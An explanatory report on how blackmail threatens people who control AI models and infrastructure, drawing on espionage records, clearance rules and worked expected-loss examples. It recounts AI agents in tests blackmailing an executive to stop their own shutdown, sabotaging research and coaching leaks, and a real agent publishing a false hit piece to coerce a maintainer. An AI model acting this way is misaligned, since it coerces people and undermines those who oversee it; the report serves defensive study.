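# Reducing the blackmail exposure of people who control AI systems and infrastructure

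## What gives a blackmailer leverage over someone who controls an AI system

Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat to reveal damaging information. Intelligence services and criminals have long used it against insiders with access to things that outsiders could not steal directly. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now employ people with this kind of access. A few can copy a trained AI model, approve its release or switch off the systems that monitor it. Others, mostly at different companies, run the data centers and power grids that the models depend on.

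An insider is anyone with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or decisions. A custodian is an insider who can release, alter or shut down an AI system or the infrastructure it runs on. A custodian's blackmail exposure is the chance of someone finding and using damaging information about them, together with the harm that revealing it would do.

Four practices reduce exposure to blackmail or limit its effects. Governments ask people with security clearances to disclose their own secrets before a blackmailer can use them. Two-person rules require a second authorized person for a sensitive action. Amnesty channels let people report that they are under pressure, or that they have already done something wrong, in exchange for a reduced punishment or none. Data minimization limits what AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email) can learn from private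 messages.

### Blackmail and its neighbors

A bribe offers the target a gain, and a threat of violence threatens a crime, but a blackmailer often threatens something legal, which is to publish a secret. The offense lies in tying publication to a demand. Legal scholars have argued for decades over whether this is a paradox. Wendy Gordon holds that it is not, and that what she calls the central case of blackmail is wrong under all the main ethical theories. In *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, Shavell (1993) argues that the ban lets people act freely without fear of having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing conduct secret. The ban protects people who control AI systems less than most, because their blackmailer may be a foreign intelligence service, which prosecutors can rarely reach, or an AI system, which no court can punish.

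Persuasion is harder to separate from blackmail, because both can cause the employer the same loss. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which an AI agent at a fictional company, Atlas, tried to alert outside researchers to a problem there and failed. Atlas then gave the evidence to a simulated junior employee, encouraged her to raise the matter externally and helped her leak it, though it had no leverage over her. Human recruiters also use persuasion. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that an adversary can hide its identity and fit its story to the employee's own beliefs, such as that the company should be more open. Protections against blackmail do little to prevent this, because a persuaded employee may have no secret to disclose, and an amnesty offers little to someone who thinks they did the right thing.

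### The custodians and what a blackmailer could demand

The people worth blackmailing fall roughly into these groups:

- **Holders of model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights has the model, free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The demand would be for a copy, or for the credentials to make one.
- **People who approve releases.** They could pass a model that had failed its safety tests.
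- **People who run monitoring.** They could delete a log, mute an alert or leave one account unwatched.
- **Administrators of clouds, data centers and grids.** They could let an intruder in or lock the owners out. The past insider cases in Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* include one in which an insider denied administrative control over parts of a city's network.
- **Executives and managers who direct any of these people.** They may never touch the system themselves, but they can order someone else to.

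Insiders are valuable to an outside attacker because they have legitimate access, understand the organization's defenses, and may have authority over others, according to *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI by Martin and Mercer (2025). Martin and Mercer consider the most harmful insiders to be those whom a capable outside actor recruits and directs. They reserve the word "insider" for people who betray trust, but since 2023 the UK's authority on personnel security has applied it to anyone with authorized access. The wider definition suits blackmail better, because the target has usually betrayed nobody when the demand arrives.

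RAND's 2024 study lists 38 routes for stealing an AI model's weights. One is "extortion", which it classes as human intelligence and lists separately from "bribes and cooperation". The term is broader than blackmail and covers threats of physical, legal and financial harm. Neither of the study's two examples depends on a secret. One is an accusation that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers, and the other is China's intimidation of exiles. The entry is good evidence that security specialists take the coercion of staff seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone has blackmailed an AI company's employee. The 32 experts RAND interviewed differed widely on how feasible the human routes were, though they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

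Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covered the theft of techniques and design know-how rather than weights. It again lists extortion, and now lists seduction separately. Such know-how can be passed on in a short conversation, so a blackmailer may only need the custodian to talk. Participants in the report's expert workshop ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. This is limited evidence about blackmail, because they stressed accidental disclosures by employees and only three of the 20 participants specialized in human intelligence attacks.

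*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's proposal for a national AI security program, deals more closely with the custodian's position. Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies, names extortion among the common threats to AI companies' staff. He adds that key people who could undermine security on their own may need special protection in the future.

### AI systems as possible blackmailers

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* recounts that Claude wrote to him threatening to tell his wife and his superiors: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The executive was a custodian in the sense above, and the secret came from his own correspondence. Anthropic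 ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers and found comparable misconduct across them. The highest reported blackmail rate was 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

That figure doesn't estimate how often an AI agent would blackmail anyone at work, because the researchers had supplied a goal, a deadline, a secret and a way to send messages. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to provide something visceral to describe to policymakers. It did show that the models could pick a damaging fact out of a mailbox, connect it to a decision they were meant to prevent and write a usable threat.

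Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the evaluation, while the older Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, according to The Next Web (2026).

How reassuring the zero is depends on how Anthropic achieved it, which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in a longer version of the same post. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chat without tools. When the models acted as agents, they seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. The team first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, which reduced misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%.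 Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user on the user's own dilemma, worked equally well.

The first of those methods can teach a model to pass a test without improving its behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the test and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on such scenarios, so the zero rates of the models that followed it are better evidence, though their training data may have included the published scenario. The figures also cover only Claude, and Anthropic concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out a case in which Claude would choose catastrophic action on its own.

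Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures in models from six developers and found other kinds of misconduct. Some models covertly sabotaged research or coached employees to disclose confidential information. The paper also describes an incident outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent published a hostile article about him to make him reverse the decision. This was an attempt to coerce a human gatekeeper by damaging his reputation, though it was not strictly blackmail, since the agent published first and held back no secret.

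Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, thinks an AI model on a classified network probably will not blackmail an official. Graves sees access as the lasting problem, because an organization gives the system sensitive material and room to act but cannot easily see what it does with them. Access seems the sounder reason to count AI systems among the possible blackmailers, since the concern holds regardless of the latest test score and applies equally to a person who hijacks an agent to read the mail.

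### The target's three options

Leverage is how much worse off the target expects to be if they refuse the blackmailer than if they comply. A small example shows what it consists of, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured.

Suppose that exposure would cost a custodian 100, counting job, marriage and reputation together. The custodian can do three things.

**Refuse.** The blackmailer carries out the threat with a probability of 0.6, so refusing costs 0.6 × 100 = 60.

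If the custodian complies, the expected loss is 50. The 0.2 chance that the secret comes out anyway accounts for 20 of this. The 0.1 chance that the employer or the police discover what the custodian did, with a penalty of 200, accounts for another 20. Guilt accounts for the remaining 10.

**If the custodian reports the demand to the employer**, the probability of exposure is lower than after a refusal, say 0.3, because investigators may stop the blackmailer, or the custodian may no longer have anything to offer. The custodian's expected loss is then 30 plus S, the loss from any sanction the employer imposes.

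Leverage is 60 − 50 = 10, and the custodian complies unless S is below 20. If an employer dismisses everyone who admits to a compromising secret, it unintentionally makes compliance the least harmful choice for the custodian.

Each protective practice changes a different term. Disclosing a secret in advance reduces the harm that exposure can do. It may only halve that harm, since someone who has told their employer about an affair may not have told their spouse, but half is enough here. Amnesty lowers S, and a two-person rule makes a forbidden act harder to hide, raising the chance of discovery from, say, 0.1 to 0.3.

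| Case | Refuse | Comply | Report | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 50 | 30 + S | Comply, unless S is below 20 |
| Disclosure halves the harm | 30 | 40 | 15 + S | Refuse, or report if S is below 15 |
| Two-person rule raises the chance of discovery to 0.3 | 60 | 90 | 30 + S | Refuse, or report if S is below 30 |
| Amnesty cuts S to 10 | 60 | 50 | 40 | Report |
| Secret ten times as damaging, no protection | 600 | 230 | 300 + S | Comply, whatever S is |

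Data minimization has no row in the table because it doesn't change any of the three costs. It makes the blackmailer less likely to have the secret, and so makes the custodian less likely to face the choice.

The starting case is finely balanced, which makes the remedies look more effective than they are. Complying stops having a lower expected loss than refusing once the harm falls to 75 or the chance of discovery reaches 0.15. In the last row, where the secret would do 1,000 in harm, halving that harm still leaves an expected loss of 300 for refusal and 130 for compliance. Raising the chance of discovery to 0.3 brings compliance only to 270, against 600 for refusal, and a full amnesty leaves reporting at 300, against 230 for compliance. For secrets of that size, it is better to keep the secret out of the blackmailer's hands and to require more than one person's consent to release a model,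 because these protections do not rely on the custodian's choice.

### Repeat demands and spent threats

A blackmailer's leverage depends on the gap between two of the probabilities above, the 0.6 chance of exposure after a refusal and the 0.2 chance after compliance. Leverage falls to zero if the custodian finds the threat slightly less credible and lowers the first to 0.5, or finds the promise of silence slightly less reliable and raises the second to 0.3. The blackmailer therefore has to convince the custodian of both the threat and the promise.

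*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture by the strategist Daniel Ellsberg (1968), addresses the first of these. It uses "blackmail" for any coercion by threat, including nuclear deterrence. In its game, the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so threats are implausible by default. Ellsberg lists ways around this, such as binding oneself irrevocably to carry out the threat, or appearing irrational. An AI agent with an email account may need few of them, because it loses almost nothing by sending a message.

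A threat that takes little effort can still fail to extract payment. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener who cannot commit to punishing a refusal or to staying silent after payment, and who can carry out the threat only once. If carrying it out would hurt the threatener at all, the victim can safely ignore it. If the threatener would gain from carrying it out, the result depends on how long the relationship lasts. When there is a known last round, nothing stops the threatener from revealing the secret after the final payment. The victim foresees this and does not pay, the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and the secret comes out. When there is no fixed end, the victim may go on paying indefinitely, because the prospect of the next payment keeps the threatener quiet.

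Custodians fall at different points between these cases. Copying a model's weights is close to a single transaction. Once the blackmailer has them, the custodian has little more to offer in return for silence, though a blackmailer who wants to hide the theft still has a reason to keep quiet. Someone who runs monitoring or administers a grid can be useful every week, so a blackmailer has more reason to protect that person and keep coming back.

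A blackmailer's second demand is also harder to refuse, because complying with the first created a new secret. RAND describes adversaries who create leverage this way by talking someone into a small breach, such as copying one file, then revealing how serious it was and threatening to turn the person in. In the worked example, a custodian who has complied once stands to lose the original 100 plus the penalty of 200. The expected loss from refusing the second demand is now 0.6 × 300 = 180. The expected loss from complying is 0.2 × 300, plus 20 for the risk of discovery and 10 for conscience, or 90, so the blackmailer's leverage has risen from 10 to 90. Reporting now means confessing to the first act as well. The risk that the original secret comes out still adds 0.3 × 100 = 30, but the sanction S now includes the penalty of 200 for that act, so the expected loss from reporting is at least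 230. An amnesty that covered only the original secret would no longer help, but one that also covered the first act would bring the expected loss from reporting back to 30, well below the 90 for complying.

A custodian who foresaw all this would treat it as a reason to refuse the first demand. But giving in can also harm other people. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that it encourages others to try the same thing, so meeting a $10,000 demand may do far more than $10,000 worth of harm. At an AI company, the next targets would probably be the custodian's colleagues. A frightened person weighing 60 against 50 has little reason to consider them, but the employer has a strong reason to, because it has to protect them all.

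## How often blackmail has turned insiders

Blackmail has seldom been the main reason that Americans spied, judging by the cases on public record. The US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center keeps a database of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) lists coercion as the main motive for five of them, all of whom began before 1980.

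### The American cases

The database covers people convicted of espionage or a closely related crime, and others against whom there was clear evidence, such as defectors and suspects who died before trial or received immunity. The researchers worked mainly from press accounts, biographies and other published sources, and used classified files to fill gaps and confirm details.

Several coders used a detailed codebook to record every motive they found evidence for, and when a person had more than one, they marked one as primary. Herbig calls this choice subjective, because the coders relied on written sources rather than interviews, and because spies tend to describe their motives in a flattering way after they are caught.

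| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, sole or primary | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties, sole or primary | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement, sole or primary | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation, sole or primary | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion, sole or primary | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coercion, at any strength | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Money was the most common motive in every period, though by only one person in the most recent. In a separate count, Taylor and Snow (2010, *Cold War Spies*) found that money was the primary motive in 55.4% of Cold War cases.

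"Coercion" includes threats against relatives in Communist Eastern Europe as well as blackmail, so fewer than five people may have spied mainly to protect a secret. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, which freed those relatives, and to the growing acceptance of gay people, which weakened the threat of outing someone. These changes can only be part of the explanation, because coercion was already absent as a leading motive among people who began spying in the 1980s, and the Wall stood for nearly all of that decade.

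The lack of coerced recruits in the post-1990 group is also weaker evidence than it looks. About 60% of that group volunteered, so no blackmailer recruited them. Family or friends brought in about 40% of the rest, which leaves roughly 16 people recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Even if one in six such recruits acted mainly under coercion, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in a group of 16. Blackmail was clearly not the usual way to recruit the Americans who got caught, but it could have been used occasionally.

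### Failure, vetting or concealment

The count may be low because blackmail works badly, because vetting had already removed the people most open to it, or because blackmailed spies tend to escape detection. If blackmail works badly, an AI company can worry less about it. If vetting explains the low count, the count understates the exposure of a company that vets its staff less thoroughly than the government does.

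Herbig's data can't show how often blackmail fails, because people who refused or reported a demand never became spies and so never entered the database. Five successes would look the same in the data whether there had been ten attempts or five thousand.

Vetting might explain the low count of coercion cases, since it turned away people whom officials thought open to blackmail, including gay employees. If vetting were the main reason, coercion should be more common among spies who had never held a clearance. The share of such spies grew after 1990, but coercion was not the main motive for any of them. This is only weak evidence against the vetting explanation, because people without clearances usually have less that a foreign service wants, so it has less reason to blackmail them.

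Concealment is harder to assess. Published sources omit spies who were never caught and cases that agencies settled quietly. But spies who were caught had good reason to mention blackmail, because it makes a crime look less willing. Yet the coders found coercion of any strength in only 11 of the 209. Concealment could explain the low count only if blackmailed spies evaded detection far more often than paid ones. That is possible, because investigators look for unexplained wealth, and someone who spies to protect a secret may have none.

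### What the Stasi recorded about its recruits

The files of East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the MfS, or Stasi) are useful because they cover agents who were still active and undetected. Müller-Enbergs (2023), in *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work*, gives figures from December 1988 for the department that ran most of the spying in West Germany. The department had recruited 60% of its West German agents through political conviction, 27% through material interests, 7% through affection for their contact and less than 1% under threat. It had about 1,550 West German informants in 1989, according to archive notes published with a dissertation by Manfred Hempel, a senior Stasi officer, so probably no more than about 15 had been recruited under threat.

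Earlier West German figures were much higher. In 1960 officials put the share who had collaborated under threat at 43%, and a figure for recruitments in 1965 was 70%. Müller-Enbergs doubts both numbers because they came from exposed agents, who may have hoped that claiming coercion would help them in court. But some of the gap may reflect a real change, since the Stasi made much more use of compromising material in the 1950s and 1960s, including evidence of a person's Nazi past.

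The Stasi's own figures, on the other hand, may understate blackmail. Its officers liked to be able to claim that a recruit had joined out of conviction, and the foreign department's regulations never used the word "blackmail", only phrases such as the "will to make amends". The true share in 1988 could well have been higher than 1%, but it would have taken a great deal of misreporting to hide anything close to 43%.

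Pressure was much more common where people had less freedom to refuse. When Hempel surveyed informants in the Potsdam region of East Germany for his 1967 dissertation, 23.4% named threats and blackmail among their reasons for joining, according to Müller-Enbergs. In the Stasi's 1987 report on 166 informers in pretrial detention, 55% fell under "reparations", its usual heading for recruitment under pressure. These figures come from different years and use different categories, and the size of Hempel's sample is unknown. The pattern still makes sense, because the Stasi could do far more to an East German who refused, especially a prisoner. An AI engineer in San Francisco is in a position closer to the West Germans', unless a hostile state can reach the engineer's family.

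Hempel also provides some of the best evidence that coercion produces worse agents. Among informants who said they had not joined voluntarily, 10.4% did poor work at first, compared with 4.2% of the willing ones. In the first group, 46.8% were ready to continue without reservations, compared with 76.0% of the willing informants. The Stasi had reached a similar view years earlier. *Richtlinie 1/58*, its 1958 directive for recruiters, listed compromising material among four main methods of recruitment. The Stasi put political conviction first because people recruited that way generally worked reliably and willingly.

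This is limited comfort for an AI developer, because a reluctant informant may be a poor source over ten years and still be able to copy a model's weights once. Almost 90% of Hempel's unwilling informants also did average work or better, even at the start.

Some coerced recruits may not have thought they were coerced. Of the informants the Stasi had recruited with compromising material, 76% told Hempel that they had decided freely. They had good reason not to complain to a Stasi officer, but the Stasi also wanted candidates to feel that the choice was their own. If another service took a similar approach, a spy, and later a researcher reading about the case, could think the motive was friendship or money.

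Counting motives at recruitment also misses blackmail used later to keep agents working. The Stasi worried that agents who worked for money would sell themselves to a higher bidder, so its 1959 regulations called for holding blackmail material on them as security. When it tried to turn another service's agent, it asked for information it could check. This tested the person's honesty and gave the Stasi something new to threaten them with.

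There is less evidence on how often Soviet services used blackmail. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) recounts that Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, named four general motives for espionage: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. This confirms that blackmail was a familiar method but does not show how often it succeeded.

### Recent targeting of AI and technology staff

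Foreign services still appear to use blackmail. In June 2026 the FBI disabled 13 websites that Chinese intelligence had allegedly used to blackmail Americans with security clearances into giving up sensitive information, according to The Star's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026). The same month, Clark (2026) described in *The FBI Warns That Chinese Spies Are Using Job Boards Like LinkedIn* how Chinese operatives look for sources through job boards. These offers are bribes or deceptions rather than blackmail, but someone who accepts money for a harmless-looking report may then have something to hide.

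For technology companies, much of the concern is about honeytraps, in which an agent uses a romantic or sexual relationship to gain access to someone. Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* summarizes The Times of London's interviews with five US intelligence experts, who described sexual entrapment as one of several tools that China and Russia use against the American technology industry. The experts gave anecdotes, which cannot establish how many employees agents have approached, let alone blackmailed.

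AI companies are spending money to counter the threat. OpenAI's counterintelligence training now teaches staff to recognize honeytraps, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) quoted the head of the security firm Strider as saying that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider's view deserves some caution because the firm has a commercial interest in the threat.

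The security company Proofpoint found that a China-aligned group had posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). A stolen login can reveal private correspondence as well as policy papers, so ordinary espionage can also produce material for blackmail.

In December 2026 a New York Times investigation reported that foreign spies were targeting US AI companies more often and more aggressively. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) covers the investigation's findings and earlier news of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated, and Huang told House committee leaders that he did not believe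 she was a spy. The allegation is not one of blackmail, but it is a reason companies might want to protect their most senior people as well as the engineers with access to model weights.

### Cheaper secrets and cheaper approaches

Nearly all the historical evidence dates from a time when finding a secret and exploiting it took skilled people months of work. The Stasi's background research on a single candidate usually took a year or more, according to Müller-Enbergs. AI agents can do much of that research quickly, perhaps even linking anonymous accounts to their owners, and can write to a thousand people almost as easily as to one.

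The February 2026 attack on the Matplotlib maintainer, described earlier, gives some idea of what this could look like. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer, Shambaugh, explains that the library has about 130 million downloads a month and requires a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution. He therefore closed the request from the agent, MJ Rathbun, as a matter of routine.

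The agent then searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him online. It published a post accusing him of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down" and a direction to have strong opinions, but no direction to harm anyone. In a follow-up post reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026), Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI.

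The agent MJ Rathbun published its post about Shambaugh without first offering to stay silent if he accepted its code, so this was not blackmail. Publishing first also lost the agent most of its leverage, because accepting the code would not have undone the damage. Shambaugh did not accept it. At most, the post could have made the next maintainer more nervous about rejecting an agent's work.

A blackmailer could have used the same research if it had turned up something damaging. Shambaugh asks how many people would pay $10,000 to keep an affair quiet, or to stop a false accusation backed by an AI-generated picture. Vetting may have helped keep the historical numbers low, but false accusations could weaken that protection because vetting cannot screen people for things they never did. False accusations can also be persuasive. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments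 he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post.

He argues that one person with a hundred agents could now harm thousands of people. He is extrapolating from a single incident, but even a method that usually fails becomes more dangerous when it is easy to repeat. As an invented example, suppose 2% of custodians would comply with a demand, each deciding independently. The chance that at least one complies is 18% if a blackmailer approaches ten of them and 98% if the blackmailer approaches 200.

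Approaching many people also makes it much harder for the blackmailer to stay hidden. At a reporting rate of 30%, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten targets reports the demand, which may give the employer time to warn the others and restrict access. If fear of dismissal cut the reporting rate to 3%, that chance would fall to 26%.

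## How security clearances use self-disclosure

A US security clearance is the government's decision to trust a person with classified information. Before the government decides, investigators ask the applicant about many of the things a blackmailer would look for, such as debts, drug use, foreign relationships and some kinds of sexual conduct. An applicant who answers honestly has less to fear from exposure, because the employer already knows. They can also report a later blackmail demand more easily, since the report no longer has to include a confession.

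In the earlier worked example, disclosure was enough to make refusing a blackmailer less harmful to the person than complying. Reporting the threat should be even less harmful, because a security office that knew the secret when it granted the clearance has little reason to punish the person for it later. This only works if officials react reasonably to what people tell them. For several decades they treated gay employees so harshly that few could safely be honest.

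### The questionnaire and the interview

RAND counts up to six steps in vetting, starting with a conditional job offer and a questionnaire. For most applicants, the questionnaire is still Standard Form 86 (SF-86), from OPM, the federal personnel office. According to its opening pages, investigators will also look into applicants' "vulnerability to exploitation or coercion". Answering is officially voluntary, but investigators can't complete a check if answers are missing, and anyone who lies can lose a job or face prosecution.

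Honest answers get a little legal protection. The government promises not to use truthful answers in three sections, or evidence derived from them, in a later criminal case against the person. Those sections cover drugs, misuse of computer systems and links to violent groups. The promise appears in a passage addressed to current federal civilian employees, so a contractor would be unwise to rely on it without legal advice. The government can also still refuse the clearance.

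The White House budget office approved a replacement form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in November 2023, with a new approach to marijuana, mental health and foreign connections, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). The rollout did not begin until April 2026. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, records just over 300 completed forms in the quarter that followed.

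An investigator may then interview the applicant about any of the answers, and some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process* states that agencies make sure applicants "are not a potential risk for blackmail". Hardly anyone could meet that standard literally, because most people have something they would rather keep private, so officials must judge how much a particular secret matters.

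### How adjudicators weigh a secret

The officials who make that decision, called adjudicators, apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent, signed the directive on December 10, 2016, according to a later Department of Energy rule. It took effect the following June.

SEAD 4 has 13 guidelines, lettered A to M, on subjects from allegiance to the use of computers. Each lists conditions that count against a person and mitigating conditions that count in their favor. Adjudicators must consider the whole person and resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Blackmail comes up mainly under foreign influence (Guideline B), sexual behavior (D) and personal conduct (E), since it has no guideline of its own. The potential for pressure or coercion is also one of nine general factors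 that adjudicators consider.

| Provision | Key wording | What it means for someone with a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline E, 16(e) | conduct or concealment that "creates a vulnerability to exploitation, manipulation, or duress" | Counts against the person, even if the conduct was legal |
| Guideline E, 17(a) | "prompt, good-faith efforts to correct the omission, concealment, or falsification" | Helps only if the correction comes before anyone confronts the person with the facts |
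| Guideline E, 17(e) | "positive steps to reduce or eliminate vulnerability" | Can reward telling a spouse or employer |
| Guideline D, 14(c) | the behavior "no longer serves as a basis for coercion, exploitation, or duress" | Applies when exposure would no longer do enough harm to matter |
| Paragraph 2(f)(1) | whether the person "voluntarily reported the information" | Gives credit to a clearance holder who comes forward |

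The first provision covers anything that could affect a person's "personal, professional, or community standing" if it became known, including affairs and embarrassing debts. The mitigating conditions, 17(e) and 14(c), don't specify who must know a secret before it stops being useful to a blackmailer.

Paragraph 2(f) deals with people who already hold a clearance. Voluntary reporting is one of six things the adjudicator considers, and another is whether to suspend the person's access while deciding. An honest report can therefore take someone off their work for a time, even if they keep their clearance. Instead of revoking a clearance, adjudicators can recommend approval with a warning, or approval with an exception and measures to manage the risk.

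Applicants who refuse to give full and truthful answers will normally receive an unfavorable decision, while those who admit a secret can still present mitigating circumstances. Whether this makes honesty the better choice for an applicant depends on how likely investigators are to find the secret anyway.

Suppose officials deny a clearance to a share *p* of the applicants who admit a certain kind of secret, and would discover it in a share *q* of those who hide it. If discovery always leads to denial, an applicant who cares only about the clearance should disclose when *p* is less than *q*. Debts appear in credit reports, so *q* is high and applicants should admit them even if officials are fairly strict. An old affair that only two people know about might have a *q* of 5%, so officials would have to forgive more than 95% of those who admit one. They could be stricter if applicants also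 feared prosecution for lying. If being caught lying is four times as bad as being denied after an honest admission, the condition becomes *p* < 4*q*, and officials could deny almost 20%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that self-disclosure works worst for well-hidden secrets, where it is most needed, unless officials are lenient or applicants have other reasons to be honest.

The government does not appear to have revised SEAD 4 in 2026. RAND (2026) published a reference sheet on how vetting works this year, and the toolkit from the same project still refers applicants to SEAD 4 for the current guidelines. The Performance Accountability Council's mid-2026 report covers new forms, standards and regulations but does not mention a revision.

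The directive exempts the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the President. It also exempts certain White House staff, unless the President or Vice President directs otherwise. The people who can give the most far-reaching orders therefore never go through this process, in which even a subcontractor's engineer may have to explain an affair to an investigator.

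### Reporting after the clearance

A companion directive, the Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), or SEAD 3, requires people to keep disclosing information after the initial clearance decision. All clearance holders must report unofficial foreign travel, contact with foreign intelligence services, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or intimacy. They must also report arrests, bankruptcy and debts more than 120 days overdue. People with Top Secret access must additionally report marriage, live-in partners, foreign roommates and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

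Clearance holders at every level must report attempted blackmail or coercion "to obtain classified information or other information specifically prohibited by law from disclosure". A report should include the date, the names of those involved, the method of contact and the kind of information sought. This wording fits espionage but doesn't clearly cover a blackmailer who wants someone to mute an alarm or approve a release, though the duty to report contact with a foreign intelligence service might still apply. An organization that feared sabotage as well as theft would need broader language.

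SEAD 3 also has no item for an affair between two Americans. An affair could expose someone to blackmail for years without their having to report it, unless the couple moved in together or the agency had added its own rules.

Clearance holders must also report on each other. Reportable signs include unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse, drug misuse, criminal conduct and apparent mental health problems that might affect someone's ability to protect secrets. This may reveal things that people hide from their employer, but it also makes cleared colleagues risky to confide in. Someone frightened by a blackmail demand who wants advice before formally reporting it may have to look elsewhere.

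A person who fails to report can lose their clearance, and SEAD 3 offers nothing in return for reporting. The positive incentive to report comes from SEAD 4 and from advice such as the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat*, which calls self-reporting "preferable to the incident or change being discovered". The agency, which runs most federal background investigations, also tells employees that seeking counseling can count in their favor, which seems useful because a distressed employee may talk to a counselor well before talking to a security officer.

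The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders at fixed intervals. It has largely replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which relies on automated record checks while a person holds a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for cleared contractors and requires a new questionnaire every five years at every clearance level.

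Continuous vetting makes some secrets much harder to keep. An arrest or unpaid debt can trigger an alert within the five years, so an employee has good reason to report it first. A private affair usually leaves no record that would trigger an alert. The old reinvestigations could include a new interview where it might come up, but under the new system it may stay hidden unless the employee mentions it or another alert leads to questions.

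More alerts also mean more work. The number waiting for follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review* (2026). *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's hope that AI can help by making many small decisions and passing the results to a human. Faster handling would matter to someone who has reported a problem and is waiting to hear whether they still have a job. It would do less about secrets that never entered a database. The files are also a target, and millions of clearance records were stolen in the 2010s.

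### The exclusion of gay employees

From the 1950s the US government dismissed gay employees and denied them clearances, partly on the ground that a blackmailer could threaten to expose them. Much of the official case for this policy came from a Senate inquiry led by Clyde Hoey, which published *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* in December 1950. The senators concluded that gay people were unsuitable for government work and were security risks.

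The senators had little evidence on blackmail and identified no American who had given up secrets because of it. Their main example was Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence officer who spied for Russia before the First World War. Historians have since argued that he did it largely for money. The senators also wrote that Nazi and Communist agents had tried to blackmail gay officials.

President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of 1953 included "sexual perversion" among the grounds for judging someone a security risk, and thousands of people lost their jobs over the following years. An amended version of the order is still one of the legal authorities for SEAD 4.

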